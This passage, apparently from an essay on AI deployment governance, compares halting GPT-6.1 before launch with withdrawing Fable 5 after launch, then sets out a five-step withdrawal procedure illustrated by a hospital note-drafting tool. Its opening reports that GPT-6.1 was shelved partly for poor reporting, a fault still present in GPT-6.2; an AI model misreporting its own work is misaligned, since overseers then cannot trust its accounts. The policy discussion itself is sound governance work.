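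Poor reporting was one of the two reasons OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1, but a related fault did not stop it from releasing GPT-6.2. The fault may be much milder in the new model. That is hard to judge, because Jain put no number on "the bar" and OpenAI's summary compares GPT-6.2 with GPT-6 rather than GPT-6.1. Bloomberg notes that the release came days before Anthropic's stock-market debut, while OpenAI was raising money. The timing proves nothing about OpenAI's motives, but a published threshold would have made it much easier to tell why OpenAI released the model despite the fault.

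### Stopping before and after launch

| | GPT-6.1 Astra, before launch | Fable 5, after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Who stopped it | the developer | the developer, under a government order |
| What users lost | a model they had never had | a model they were using, without notice |
| What they could use instead | GPT-6 Astra | Opus 4.8 and other Claude models |
| Time until users got a new or restored model | 50 days | 19 days |
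| What changed | a new version | the same model with another classifier |
| Who could check the reason | mainly OpenAI | Anthropic, Amazon and government testers |

Fable 5 returned sooner, but stopping it did more harm to users. The figures are not a fair comparison of the two methods, because the faults differed and the government controlled one of the dates. Outsiders also find it harder to learn from a stop before launch. They could not test GPT-6.1, so they have to rely on OpenAI's account of its faults and the improvement since.

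Stopping early can also be a mistake. A developer that cancels every model with a fault will deprive people of useful tools and may miss faults that appear only outside its own laboratory. But if it is unsure whether a system is safe, it has reason to settle the doubt before launch, when stopping is less disruptive.

### A procedure for withdrawing

1. **Announce the trigger before launch.** Say what result will lead to a pause, who can order it, and what would allow the system to return. Users can then prepare, and a pause will look less like a panic. Some triggers invite abuse. If a developer promises to shut down after any jailbreak, a competitor could cause a shutdown by finding a trivial one, so the trigger should include how serious the jailbreak is.

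2. **Narrow the release if that removes the danger.** Block the faulty use, restore a human check or go back to an earlier version. If nobody yet knows where the danger lies, or if it could kill people, pause everything first and reopen in stages. Set a limit on repairs as well. EuroBank's managers fixed one symptom after another for about a year, so a charter might require withdrawal if the same fault returns after two attempts to narrow it.

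3. **Offer a fallback at the same moment.** Tell users which system to use instead, and let them export their work. Test the fallback while the release is going well, because an old system that nobody has opened for a year may not start.

4. **Give the decision to someone new.** A person or committee that did not approve the release should decide whether it returns. New leaders have their own bias, since some like to cancel whatever their predecessor began. They should therefore give their reasons in writing against the original conditions.

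5. **Publish the finding.** Say what went wrong, whom it affected and what has to change. If the details would help attackers, fix the fault first and publish them afterwards. Hiding a fault can turn a pause into an ending, as Cruise found when California suspended its permits partly for misrepresenting a crash.

The hospital can use its earlier figures to see what narrowing is worth. Suppose reviewers check 1,000 notes and find 10 serious errors, 9 of them among the 150 notes about patients who take five or more medicines. Chance alone would hardly ever put so many errors in so small a group. If the tool stops drafting notes for those patients, it keeps about 85 per cent of its benefit and loses about 90 per cent of its errors:

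| | All patients | Without patients on five or more medicines |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved per year | £300,000 | £255,000 |
| Cost of errors per year | £350,000 | £35,000 |
| Result | loses £50,000 | gains £220,000 |

The hospital should confirm this with a fresh sample, but it need not wait for one before protecting the patients at risk. Its notice could read:

"From today, the note-writing tool will not draft notes for patients who take five or more medicines. Our reviewers found serious errors in 9 of 150 such notes. Doctors will dictate these notes instead, and we are contacting the patients concerned. The tool remains in use for other patients. A committee that did not approve the original rollout will decide by 30 September whether to restore it, extend the restriction or remove the tool."
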